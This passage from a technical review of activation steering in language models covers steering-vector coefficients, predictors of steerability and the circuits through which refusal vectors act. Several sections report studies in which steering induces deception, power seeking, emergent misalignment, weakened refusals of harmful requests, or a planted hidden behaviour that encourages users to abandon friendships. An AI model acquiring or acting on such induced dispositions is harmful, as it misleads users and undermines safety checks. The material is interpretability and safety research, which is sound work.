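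Because the two influences add up, a coefficient that has little effect on a short prompt could change the model's behaviour on a longer prompt that already pushes it in the same direction. The formula held only for coefficients between −3 and 3 for some personalities, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for others. Beyond that range, the vector probably pushes the stream into states that the model never produces on its own.

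### Fifty behaviours

Most early studies of steering tested only a few behaviours. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 on Llama 3.1 8B, always at layer 15. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that called for it and five that called for its opposite or for something neutral. They paired every prompt with 20 questions, which gave 200 examples, and took the difference of means. GPT-4.1 then scored the steered model's answers from 0 to 100 for how well they showed the behaviour. The table compares the average scores from steering with those from telling the same model how to behave.

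| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering had its largest advantages over prompting on behaviours including sycophancy, hallucination and power seeking. Its results on style varied a lot. It worked well for double spacing but was often worse than prompting for writing in capital letters.

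Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has, but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. This is plausible, since one fixed direction is unlikely to hold the many facts of a person's life. However, the categories ranked differently in a separate analysis in the same paper, which varied the coefficient from 1 to 20. Character types and style had the highest peak scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviour peaked lower and faded sooner as the coefficient rose. Public figures did badly in both analyses, so that result is the most reliable. Both rankings may also underrate some behaviours, because only one layer was tested.

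As the coefficient rose, the behaviour became stronger and then weaker, while the quality of the text kept falling. Scores for coherence and relevance approached zero at high coefficients. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. Their relevance to the question averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models that Bas and Novak prompted. If these averages include the highest coefficients, they exaggerate the damage at a sensible coefficient. Even so, a high score for a personality trait doesn't mean that the answer was useful.

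A larger set of examples allowed stronger steering. Bas and Novak suggest that about 10 examples are enough to find the direction and that 100 or more reduce the noise in it, although they show detailed results for only one character, a vegan. If each pair's difference is the true direction plus random noise with total variance $s^2$, then the average of $n$ differences contains noise of length about $s/\sqrt{n}$. The coefficient multiplies this noise as well as the direction. Going from 10 examples to 100 cuts the noise by a factor of about 3.2, so if only noise damaged the text, the coefficient could be about three times as large.

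Bas and Novak found that the measured difference between the two groups shrank as they added examples, even though steering improved. The same calculation explains this, because random noise makes a vector longer, so a vector made from a few examples can look stronger than it is.

### Effects that vary and reverse

In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested difference-of-means vectors on many behaviours and found that the effect varied widely between inputs, which average scores don't show. Some behaviours could not be steered at any layer or coefficient, and for some the vector had the opposite of the intended effect. According to Bas and Novak's summary, Tan and colleagues also found that biases in the examples, presumably like the preference for option A described above, accounted for much of the effect on individual inputs.

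Tan and colleagues measured steerability on multiple-choice questions. At each coefficient, they subtracted the logit of the answer that doesn't show the behaviour from the logit of the answer that does. They fitted a straight line to these differences and took its slope as the steerability. If the differences are −2, 0 and 2 at coefficients of −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 2. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect. If the slope is 3 on 70% of prompts and −1 on the rest, the average is 1.8, which looks like success even though the vector has the opposite effect on 30% of prompts.

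This doesn't contradict the regular curve that Bigelow and colleagues found, because they fitted their formula to averages over many prompts. The average shift can be constant even when individual prompts shift in opposite directions.

### Predicting whether a vector will work

Researchers would waste less time on bad vectors if they could tell from the examples whether a vector would work. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for warning signs in 36 of these multiple-choice datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were further apart along the vector.

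It matters whether the differences point in similar directions. If two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), their average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If the differences are instead (3, 0) and (−1, 0), the average is (1, 0), which is the exact opposite of the second difference. Adding this vector may well reverse the behaviour on prompts that resemble the second pair.

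Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the search to 38 datasets and six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Their best predictor compares the distance between the two groups with the spread inside them:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

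The denominator is the total variance of the activations in the two groups. If the squared distance is 4 in two datasets, but the total variance is 4 in one and 40 in the other, their scores are 1 and 0.1. The table shows how well this and three other measures correlated with steerability. (Manifold capacity measures how easily a flat boundary separates the groups, and intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent ways in which the differences vary.)

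| Measure | Correlation in each of six models | All models, controlling for dataset | All models, controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance relative to spread | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Agreement among differences | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

To find out why the first two measures work, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations in which they knew the true direction. Distance relative to spread had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the vector matched that direction, but only a weak relation to the number of other features active at the same time. This suggests that many vectors fail because the examples did not isolate the behaviour.

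Bas and Novak found no relation between separation and success across their 50 behaviours (r = −0.045). They measured separation as a difference without dividing it by the spread, so a long, noisy vector would have counted as well separated. They also describe the measure inconsistently, as a difference between activations in one place and between trait scores in another. The two studies also measured success differently, one by the logits of two answer options and the other by whole responses.

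Correlations of 0.69 to 0.82 leave between a third and a half of the variation unexplained. They also don't show that better separation causes better steering. Bhattarai and Alhanai didn't check the quality of any free-form text. Their measure is best used to reject a vector before spending time on it.

Billa's logit-lens score is a different kind of predictor, based on whether the model's own output step can already decode the concept at some layer. Billa built 25 sets of prompts, each with two possible answers, such as "Europe" or "Asia". In five models, with 23 or 24 sets used for each, the best score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how much steering could raise the probability of the chosen answer.

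Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score zero and can't be steered. Among concepts that scored above 0.1, the correlation was still 0.86 in Qwen 7B (13 sets) and 0.84 in Llama 8B (14 sets), but only 0.52 in Gemma 2 2B (12 sets) and 0.50 in Pythia 2.8B (9 sets). Billa first tested five less uniform kinds of question, and there the correlation was 0.18, which was not significant. The score seems to work for comparing similar concepts, but not for comparing tasks that differ in format and number of answers.

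The logit-lens score should predict steering because, if later layers did nothing, adding $\alpha v$ would raise a token's logit by $\alpha$ times the dot product of $v$ with that token's stored vector, apart from normalisation. The vector can therefore promote "Europe" directly only if it points towards that token's stored vector. For even and odd numbers, the score in Gemma was a moderate 0.27, but more than 13,000 other tokens matched the steering vector better than "odd" did. Steering raised the probability of "odd" by less than 0.01.

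### Four kinds of failure

Billa also used a clustering algorithm to sort individual failures into four groups by what was happening inside the model at the chosen layer. The percentages are ranges across three of the original question types.

| Failure | Share of failures | What the model's activations show | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | The stream points away from the steering vector | Accept that the model may lack the knowledge |
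| Looks like a success | 10–35% | Nothing unusual; the right token ranks second to fifth | Look at more than the top answer |
| Chaotic | 10–27% | Small random changes have large effects on the output | Try a neighbouring layer |
| Low engagement | About 10% | Small changes have hardly any effect, and the concept is weak | None; the model barely processes the prompt |

The clusters were only moderately distinct, and the explanations are Billa's interpretation. Billa made each vector by subtracting the average for prompts with other answers, and then added it to those same prompts. Their streams are likely to point away from the vector even if the model represents the concept, so a stream that points away doesn't necessarily mean that the concept is missing on that prompt.

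The second group deserves the most attention when counting successes. If steering moves the intended token from hundredth place to second, the result counts as a complete failure in a test that checks only the top answer, even though a slightly higher coefficient might have moved the token to first.

### The same recipe in other models

A method that works in one model may not work in the next. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested two related techniques on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Both use a vector in place of the examples in a prompt. Such examples might be several words paired with their opposites, after which the model gives the opposite of a new word. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with examples, and researchers add it to the residual stream when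 the prompt has none. A task vector is the whole state of the stream at one layer, and researchers copy it from a prompt with examples into one without.

Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors and task vectors on 11 tasks, including opposites, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They compared each result with the same model's accuracy when it saw five examples. With default settings, function vectors reached 90% of that accuracy in only 20% of combinations of model and task. A search over layers, coefficients and numbers of heads raised this to 52%. Task vectors reached 90% of the five-example accuracy in 35% of combinations, after a search over layers.

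These figures are generous, because Da Silva and colleagues reported the best result from their search instead of choosing the settings on separate data. The best settings also varied between models and tasks. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the function vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads, an eighth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512 heads.

Neither technique is the same as a difference-of-means vector for a behaviour like sycophancy, so the percentages don't apply to such vectors, but the general problem probably does. Bigelow and colleagues found that their difference-of-means vectors had no clear effect in some models, such as Microsoft's phi-4-mini.

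### Adjusting the coefficient for each token

A fixed coefficient is too strong for some inputs and too weak for others. Vogels and colleagues instead calculate a coefficient for every token. They first record the activations on prompts where the model shows the behaviour, and then steer as far as possible without leaving the region those activations occupy:

$$\alpha_{\ell,p} = \max\{\alpha : d(h_{\ell,p} + \alpha v_\ell) \le \varepsilon\}$$

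The distance $d$ accounts for how much the recorded activations vary in each direction, and 95% of the activations lie within $\varepsilon$ of their centre. If no coefficient brings the stream within $\varepsilon$ of that centre, the method uses the coefficient that brings it closest. It also skips layers where the vector doesn't separate the two groups well.

Vogels and colleagues tested this on six models and seven datasets. They ranked four methods on each combination of model and dataset, with 1 as the best. Their method had an average rank of 1.67. MERA, which steers only when a probe predicts that the model is likely to make an error, averaged 1.93. Fixed coefficients of 1.5 and 1 averaged 2.52 and 3.07. They report that the steered text stayed coherent.

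The fixed coefficients often had almost no effect, so a higher one might have narrowed the gap with the adaptive method. The adaptive method also clearly lowered both Qwen models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the fixed coefficients barely changed them. Keeping activations within a normal range for the behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee that the vector captures the intended behaviour.

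Changing the wording of the examples has not solved the problem either. Braun compared seven types of prompt for making vectors. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in noticeably different directions, but they worked about equally well overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

### Off-target effects

A steering vector can also change behaviour unrelated to its purpose. Earlier work found that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on other topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vector could have the same effect without changing the model's weights. They trained copies of six models on insecure code and recorded how this changed the average activations on coding requests. They then multiplied that change by 3 and added it to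 the original models' activations.

On two collections of harmful requests, the original models gave coherent harmful answers at most 4.3% of the time. With the vector, the rate was 11% to 62%, depending on the model and collection. In every case, it was higher than for the copy trained on insecure code.

The comparison with training depends on the coefficient. A coefficient of 1 adds roughly the change that training made at those layers, and at that strength the rate of harmful answers in one Qwen model was 0.3%. The rate rose to 37% at a coefficient of 2.5. It fell to zero at 5 because the model could barely answer at all, with only 4 of 313 answers coherent. A safety test that ignores text quality would count this drop as an improvement.

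Since both collections consist of harmful requests, the results may reflect weaker refusals more than a general change in character. Vectors from training on secure code had no comparable effect, so the source of the vector matters. But Cao and colleagues cite other studies in which even random vectors weakened refusals, and vectors meant to enforce a format such as JSON made models easier to manipulate into harmful answers. They also cite a study by Dunefsky and Cohan in which a trained vector that made a model write vulnerable code also produced harmful answers to unrelated questions.

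Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioral Couplings* that even a steering vector for a writing style can bring out harmful behaviour. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 invented documents about a character called Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages people from keeping their human friends. After this training, the model showed neither behaviour. They then made a steering vector for the rubber-duck style alone. When they added it, the model adopted the style, but at some layers and coefficients up to 70% of its answers also encouraged users to let their friendships go.

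Two other invented characters gave similar results, with peaks of 60% and 90%. The same vectors had no such effect in a model that had not been given the documents. These peaks come from the most effective combinations of layer and coefficient, and each is probably based on only ten answers.

Steering towards one behaviour can still produce the other after the overlap between their vectors is removed. Hahm and colleagues projected the second behaviour's direction out of the first behaviour's vector, but the second behaviour still appeared in up to 60% to 80% of answers, depending on the character. Later layers presumably connect the two behaviours, in which case removing the overlap where the vector is added can't separate them.

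The researchers planted these links deliberately, and they don't know how often ordinary training creates similar ones. After they used unlearning to remove the second behaviour, training the model on the first no longer produced it. They didn't test whether this also protects against steering, and the method requires knowing in advance which behaviour to remove.

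## How a steering vector acts through circuits

A steering vector changes the residual stream directly, but its effect on the text depends largely on what later components do with the changed stream. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced this effect for refusal in three chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 families, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Adding their vector raised Gemma's refusal rate on the harmless requests in the test set from about 1% to 100%.

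### The same text with and without the vector

Cheng and colleagues searched for circuits by comparing two runs on the same text, one steered and one not, whereas circuit searches usually compare two prompts. The runs are identical up to the layer where the vector is added, so only connections from that layer onward can carry its effect. Gemma has 8,790 such connections, Llama 124,441 and Qwen 195,865.

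They scored the connections with EAP-IG, which normally moves from one prompt to its partner in small steps. Here it turns up the vector in small steps instead:

$$\hat{c}(u \to v) = (z_u^{\text{steered}} - z_u^{\text{base}})^\top \, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial m\big(H + \frac{k}{K}\alpha S\big)}{\partial h_v}$$

$H$ is the unsteered stream at the steering layer, $S$ is the vector repeated at every token, and $\alpha$ is the coefficient. The other symbols have the same meaning as before, and $K$ is 10.

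A refusal spans many tokens, so the researchers measured the effect of steering across the whole answer. At each position, they gave the steered and unsteered runs the same preceding text. The metric $m$ is the logit of the token the steered model predicts minus the logit of the token the unsteered model predicts. Suppose someone asks for a bread recipe, and the steered model predicts "I" (as in "I cannot") as the first token while the unsteered model predicts "Here". At that position, the metric measures how far each connection shifts the choice from "Here" to "I". After "I cannot help", both models may predict "with". Positions where the predictions match contain no information about steering, so the researchers left them out and averaged over the rest.

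Researchers tested each circuit by steering the model while holding every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value. About 900 connections in Gemma (10% of its connections), 13,500 in Llama (11%) and 16,100 in Qwen (8%) were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect. The connections outside a circuit recovered almost none of the effect by themselves.

Unlike in an ordinary faithfulness test, the rest of the model runs as it would without the vector, which probably avoids much of the context distortion. But these circuits therefore carry only the *change* towards refusal, and depend on the rest of the model to process the request and write a grammatical answer.

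### Different vectors, similar circuits

In Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues compared three refusal vectors for the same layer: a difference of means, a vector trained by next-token prediction and one trained by preference optimisation. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42. Yet a larger circuit for one vector contained about 90% or more of the connections in a smaller circuit for another. A circuit found with one vector also transmitted most of the effect of the others, whereas random circuits of twice the size transmitted less than 10%.

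Two very different steering vectors can act through the same circuit because a component responds only to some directions in the residual stream. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but a neuron that adds the two coordinates responds identically to both.

However, the overlap may not be specific to refusal. All three vectors are added at the same layer, and the metric compares similar kinds of words each time. Some of the shared connections could be a general route from that layer to the output that would also carry the effect of a vector for politeness or optimism. The comparison with random circuits doesn't rule this out, because most random connections matter little for any behaviour. A vector for a different behaviour would be a better control, but the study covers only refusal.

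### Where to look and what to copy

An attention head determines where to attend separately from what to copy. To determine where to attend, the QK circuit computes a query for the current token and a key for each token that the current one can attend to. The dot products of the query with the keys, after scaling and softmax, give the attention weights $A_{pj}$, the share of position $p$'s attention that goes to position $j$. The OV circuit then multiplies the residual stream at each position by a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$, and the head averages the results using the attention weights.

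A steering vector could act through either circuit, so Cheng and colleagues blocked one at a time. To block the QK circuit, they ran the model without steering before generating each token, stored all the attention weights, and used them in the steered run. They did the same with the value vectors, which carry the content to be copied. In two narrower tests, they subtracted the steering vector only from the input the attention heads use to compute their values, or only from the input to the MLPs.

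The table shows how often the steered models refused harmless requests. The last column gives the average loss in steering performance, in percentage points, across all three models, and also includes tests on harmful requests.

| Route blocked | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% | 98% | – |
| Attention weights (QK) | 97% | 86% | 93% | 8.83 |
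| Values (OV) | 43% | 1% | 51% | 64 |
| Vector's direct effect on values | 65% | 11% | 81% | 47 |
| Vector's direct effect on MLPs | 71% | 47% | 38% | 45.17 |

Freezing the attention weights barely weakened the steering effect, so the vector can steer the model with little change to which tokens the heads attend to. Freezing the values weakened the effect far more. The frozen attention weights still depend on the words the steered model has already written, because the unsteered run's input includes those words too.

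The arithmetic of attention helps to explain this. Without normalisation, a head's output at position $p$ after steering is

$$\sum_j A_{pj}(h_j + \alpha s)W_{OV} = \sum_j A_{pj}h_j W_{OV} + \alpha\, s W_{OV}$$

because the attention weights add up to 1. The head therefore writes the same extra vector, $sW_{OV}$, wherever it looks. Real models normalise the stream first, which rescales this vector by an amount that depends on the text but leaves its direction alone. If $\gamma$ is the list of fixed scaling factors in that step, the direction is

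$$\text{svv} = (s \odot \gamma)\,W_{OV}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Cheng and colleagues call this the head's steering value vector.

The derivation holds only if the vector is present at every token. If a researcher steered only some positions, the extra term would depend on the head's attention weights on those positions. The vector also alters queries and keys, so it could have changed the attention weights a lot. Only the freezing experiment shows that changes in these weights mattered little for refusal.

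The steering value vectors can be easier to interpret than the steering vector. When the researchers applied the logit lens to Gemma's next-token vector, they got unrelated strings such as "disambiguazione" and "httphttps". After one head in layer 16 had transformed the same vector, the top tokens included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". This head promoted similar words for all three vectors. Other heads were less clear. The top 20 tokens for one head in layer 17 included "never" and "malignant" but also "ciudad" and "jButton". Another head in that layer worked against the steering, and its tokens made sense only after the researchers reversed the sign.

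The difference-of-means vector also acts through the MLPs, not only through attention. They received at least half of its strongest connections in all three models. In Qwen, removing the vector's direct effect on the MLPs reduced refusals of harmless requests more than freezing all the attention values did. Cheng and colleagues did not study in detail what the MLPs do with the vector.

### Dropping most of the vector

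The same gradients show which entries of a steering vector matter. Cheng and colleagues calculated how strongly the metric responded to each entry, and set the entries with the weakest or negative responses to zero. Steering kept most of its performance until they had zeroed about 85% of the entries in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama.

Simpler ways of choosing which entries to drop also work up to a point. Dropping a random 40% or the smallest 80% did little harm, which suggests that the vectors contain a lot of redundancy and that gradients help mainly when even more entries are dropped. With about 95% of the difference-of-means vector removed, Gemma still refused 93.5% of harmless requests if the researchers had chosen the entries to keep by gradient, but only 52% if they had kept the largest ones. Even with gradients, Llama's refusal rate fell from 96.5% with about 4% of the entries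 left to 11.5% with less than 1% left.

Removing entries from the steering vector increased its side effects. The researchers measured perplexity on a general collection of text, where higher perplexity means worse predictions. For Gemma, it was 12.8 without steering, 17.6 with the full vector and 20.1 with 84% of the entries removed. It rose in Llama and Qwen too. The discarded entries may have been cancelling some of the disturbance from the others. A sparse vector is still useful for studying how steering works, but it doesn't necessarily steer more precisely.

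### Vectors for mathematical reasoning

Mathematical reasoning is a useful comparison for steering because a model can't solve a problem just by adopting a standard kind of answer. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers to maths problems. They added one vector at one layer. Without a vector, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3% on six maths tests when sampling its answers. A vector in the last layer raised this to 29.4%, and one in layer 14 raised it to 40.0%. Training the whole model raised it to 43.8%.

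No later layer can process the last-layer vector, so it only changes the scores of the next token. Its main effect was to make the model start its answer with "To". When Sinii and colleagues put "To" at the end of each prompt and used no vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's benefit. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the favoured opening was "Step", and the benefit was smaller.

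A vector added at the second-to-last layer passes through one more layer before the output. In Qwen, adding it after the last layer's attention block instead preserved more than half of the benefit, so much of the effect came through that layer's MLP or directly from the output step. Feeding the vector only to the values of one particular head restored the rest, while feeding it to any single head's queries or keys did little. This agrees with the refusal result. The results for Llama were less clear, because no single head accounted for the part of the benefit that came through attention. That part may have depended on several heads together.

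Vectors in different layers seem to work in different ways. When the shift from an early vector reached a later layer, it was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained for that layer. But the shifts became similar just before the output, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75 for vectors in every layer except the last. The shared refusal circuits may therefore depend on the vectors being added at the same layer. Sinii and colleagues could not determine how the middle-layer vectors work, although these were among the most effective.

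*Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, by Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), offers a partial explanation for why middle layers work better. They trained vectors to imitate models already trained with reinforcement learning, and one fixed vector per layer recovered over 85% of the improvement on most tasks. Vectors near the output did worse, but they improved when their strength could vary from token to token. Adding the same number of parameters without letting the strength vary did not help. A vector added earlier can stay fixed because later components respond to it differently depending on the context, and few such components remain near the output.

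Cai and colleagues also trained a series of vectors, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. On a science test, the first set gave 67.5% accuracy and the eighth gave 62.0%. This supports the finding from research on refusal that vectors that point in different directions can have similar effects. However, when Sinii and colleagues trained perpendicular replacements for single vectors in layers 14 and 15, neither worked as well as the original.

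### Edits that do redirect attention

Refusal may be unusually easy to steer without redirecting attention. Refusals open with much the same words whatever the request, so adding a constant vector that makes those words more likely can work. This approach may not work for a task that requires the model to find a particular piece of information.

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) give an example in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* of an edit that worked almost entirely by changing which positions the attention heads attended to. They studied Ouro-2.6B, which runs text through the same layers several times. The model read about a letter passing from person to person and had to say who held it after eight transfers. The researchers trained a linear layer to edit the stream between passes, and the model got 251 of 256 questions right with the edit and none without it. When they copied only the attention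 weights of 16 heads from the edited run into the unedited one, the model got 248 right. When they copied only the values, it got none right.

This edit changes each token's state by a different amount, unlike an ordinary steering vector. It still shows that a change to the residual stream can act through the QK circuit when the task is to look something up.

Where the vector enters also matters. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) studied vectors that researchers add to a head's queries instead of the residual stream. Queries affect only the attention weights, so these vectors have no other way to act. With a vector $r$ and coefficient $\lambda$, the score for token $j$ changes by

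$$\delta_j = \frac{\lambda\, r^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $k_j$ is the token's key and $d$ is the length of the key. If every score rises by the same amount, softmax cancels the change. The vector therefore works only by favouring some tokens over others. When Luo and colleagues removed the parts of the vector that did this most, the side effects shrank, but the steering effect largely disappeared too.

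### The model's own route

A steering vector can act through a different circuit from the one that produces the behaviour without steering. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for? (2023)* illustrates this with a tiny network. Its three units take the values $x$, 0 and $x$ when the input is $x$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output therefore always equals $x$ and comes only from the third unit. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 0 and patches in the activations from an input of 1, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units. Both units become 0.5, and the output becomes 1, as if the input had changed. The first unit has no connection to the output, so the patch works entirely through the second, which is always 0 in normal use.

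Training a direction to have a large effect can encourage this kind of result. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared patching trained directions with replacing the model's whole state at the same place. In one small Qwen model, patching one trained direction just before the output moved the answer to a sentiment question about three times as far as replacing the whole state. This is possible because the rest of the state pushes the answer the other way. If the whole state moves the answer by 1 and the direction alone moves it by 3, the rest moves it by −2. Most of this excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of the whole state instead of to make the desired answer as likely as possible. Inside six small models, replacing the whole state had no clear effect at 4,630 places, but patching a trained direction had a clear effect at 4,300 of them.

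Two of the three refusal vectors were also trained for their effect, so the same concern applies to them. It's reassuring that they shared most of their circuits with the third, a difference of means, which was not trained for its effect.

A steering vector's size is another warning sign. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested function vectors for putting verbs into the past tense in Qwen and translating into Spanish in Llama. They measured how much the stream at the steering layer differed between prompts with correct examples and prompts with the same examples scrambled. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as this natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. They produced 54% and 82% of the effect of copying the final token's state from the correct prompt at that layer and every later one. When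 the researchers shrank the vectors to the length of the natural difference, the effect fell below 2%. Copying the correct prompt's state at the steering layer alone also had almost no effect.

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a model to track a changing state and edited its internal record of it. The model then usually applied the next step to the edited value, and gave a different result when they changed the step. This is much better evidence that the model is using the edited information than a changed answer alone would be. The tests of function vectors covered only one task and one layer per model, so the natural versions of those skills may be spread over several layers or tokens.

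The objection about size applies less to the difference-of-means refusal vector. At a coefficient of 1, the vector has the same length as the average difference between the model's states on harmful and harmless requests, although steering adds it at every token, including many where no such difference would normally occur. But Cheng and colleagues found their circuits only by comparing steered with unsteered runs. To learn whether the model uses the same circuits when it refuses without steering, researchers would have to search unsteered runs for circuits that distinguish harmful from harmless requests, and check whether they match.

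## Circuit interventions and steering vectors compared

A toy calculation shows how ablation and steering can fail on different inputs. Suppose a model shows an unwanted behaviour whenever an internal score is above 0, and the score starts at −1. When the prompt contains a trigger, component A adds 3, which brings the score to 2. Component B is a backup that adds 2 only when the trigger is present and A adds less than 1. A useful function of the model depends on the same score and works as long as the score stays above −2.

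The table shows the score after each edit. The steering vector lowers the score by 2.5 at a later layer, where neither component can respond to it.

| Edit | Trigger (A adds 3) | Strong trigger (A adds 6) | No trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Ablate A | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Ablate A and B | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Multiply A by −0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| Add the vector | −0.5 | 2.5 | −3.5 |

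Ablating A alone lowers the score only to 1, because B partly compensates for the loss (self-repair), so the behaviour persists. Ablating both components lowers the score to −1, the same as without the trigger. The steering vector also works on an ordinary trigger, and it doesn't require finding A or B first.

But the vector fails on the other two kinds of prompt. When A adds 6, the score falls only from 5 to 2.5, and the behaviour continues. Prompts without a trigger need no intervention, but the vector lowers their score to −3.5 and the useful function stops working. No other coefficient would solve this, because stopping the behaviour on an ordinary trigger takes a push of at least 2, and the useful function keeps working on prompts without a trigger only if the push is less than 1.

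Inverting A at half strength also stops the behaviour, even if no one has found B. Similarly, inverting one neuron in Gemma 4 E2B did more than zeroing three. The inversion doesn't affect prompts without the trigger, because A adds nothing there. But the edit grows with A's contribution, so on a strong trigger the score drops to −2 and the useful function just fails.

The example favours ablation because it assumes that the researcher has found B, which is easy to miss because ablating B by itself changes nothing. It also assumes that A and B have no other functions. If another part of the model used A's output directly, ablating A would break that part, whereas the steering vector would leave it intact.

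### The main differences

This table compares the usual version of each method. There are exceptions to most of the entries.

| | Circuit intervention | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on input | Scaling or zeroing has little effect where the component is inactive | Adds the same push wherever the researcher applies it |
| Dose | Ablation removes the whole contribution; scaling needs a coefficient | Always needs a coefficient, which researchers find by trial and error |
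| Selectivity | Depends on whether the components have other jobs | Depends on what else the direction carries and how later layers respond |
| Data | Usually pairs of prompts and a measure of the behaviour | Usually contrasting examples of the behaviour |
| Computing cost | Forward and backward passes to score components, then tests of each edit | Forward passes to make the vector, then tests of layers and coefficients |
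| Reversibility | Immediate for edits to activations; edits to weights need the original weights | Immediate, unless someone builds the vector into the weights |
| What a success proves | The behaviour depended on these components in the test | This push is enough to change the behaviour in the test |

The two methods depend on the input differently, which Shone and Dunlap sum up by calling a neuron a context-gated steering vector. In the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied, neurons had most of their influence when their activations were in the top or bottom 3% of their values, so switching a neuron off should matter mainly on a small share of tokens.

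Some edits fall between the two methods. In a widely read experiment, researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the mathematical performance of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, and Astra wrote a program that changed some of the model's MLP weights. It had found that the model often got stuck in loops. It then wrote pairs of short texts with and without repetition, and used them to calculate a direction for looping. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, showed that the resulting edit is equivalent to steering with a strength that varies with the text. The algebra for an edit of this kind is short. If $W$ is the matrix that turns a layer's neuron activations $a$ into its output, then

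$$(W + \alpha\, d\, s^\top)\,a = Wa + \alpha\,(s^\top a)\,d$$

where $d$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is a constant. The vector $s$ determines how strongly each text triggers the push. When the researchers trained this "sensing vector", the edit worked even better.

This is more selective than an ordinary steering vector. A neuron can be more selective still, since its nonlinear activation function can keep it close to zero on most inputs. The example also shows that whether an edit can be reversed depends on how researchers make it. Even an ordinary steering vector can become permanent if they add it as a constant to a layer's output.

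### Dose, and what a success proves

Ablation can remove at most a component's entire contribution, although the replacement value can still overshoot, as zero sometimes does. A steering vector's coefficient has no such limit, and changing it may alter the kind of effect the vector has as well as its strength.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a model towards a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment, at each of four coefficients. Each coefficient produced only its own task, so increasing the coefficient did not produce more of the same behaviour. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards one task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

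Hewitt trained the vectors to have these properties, so the results don't show that a difference of means would behave the same way. Bigelow and colleagues found that difference-of-means vectors had a regular effect over a limited range of coefficients. But Hewitt argues that nobody has given a good reason to call a difference of means more natural than a trained vector. In practice, a vector needs testing at the coefficient people will use, and again if they combine it with another vector.

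Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, found that text became much more repetitive as they strengthened a steering vector, but repetition hardly changed as they turned down a small set of neurons. Repetition is only a rough measure of quality.

Hewitt's vectors are also a reason to doubt the common inference that if adding a direction makes a model write negative reviews, the model uses that direction to represent negativity. A direction that also produces three other behaviours at other strengths can't simply represent negativity. In the toy example, the vector stops the behaviour without changing A or B, so its success isn't evidence about which components cause the behaviour.

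Ablation gives better evidence about causes than steering does, but mainly when it changes the behaviour. If removing components A and B together changes the behaviour, then the behaviour depended on at least one of them. An ablation that changes nothing is much weaker evidence that a component played no part, because other components can compensate for its loss (self-repair).

### A common test for steering

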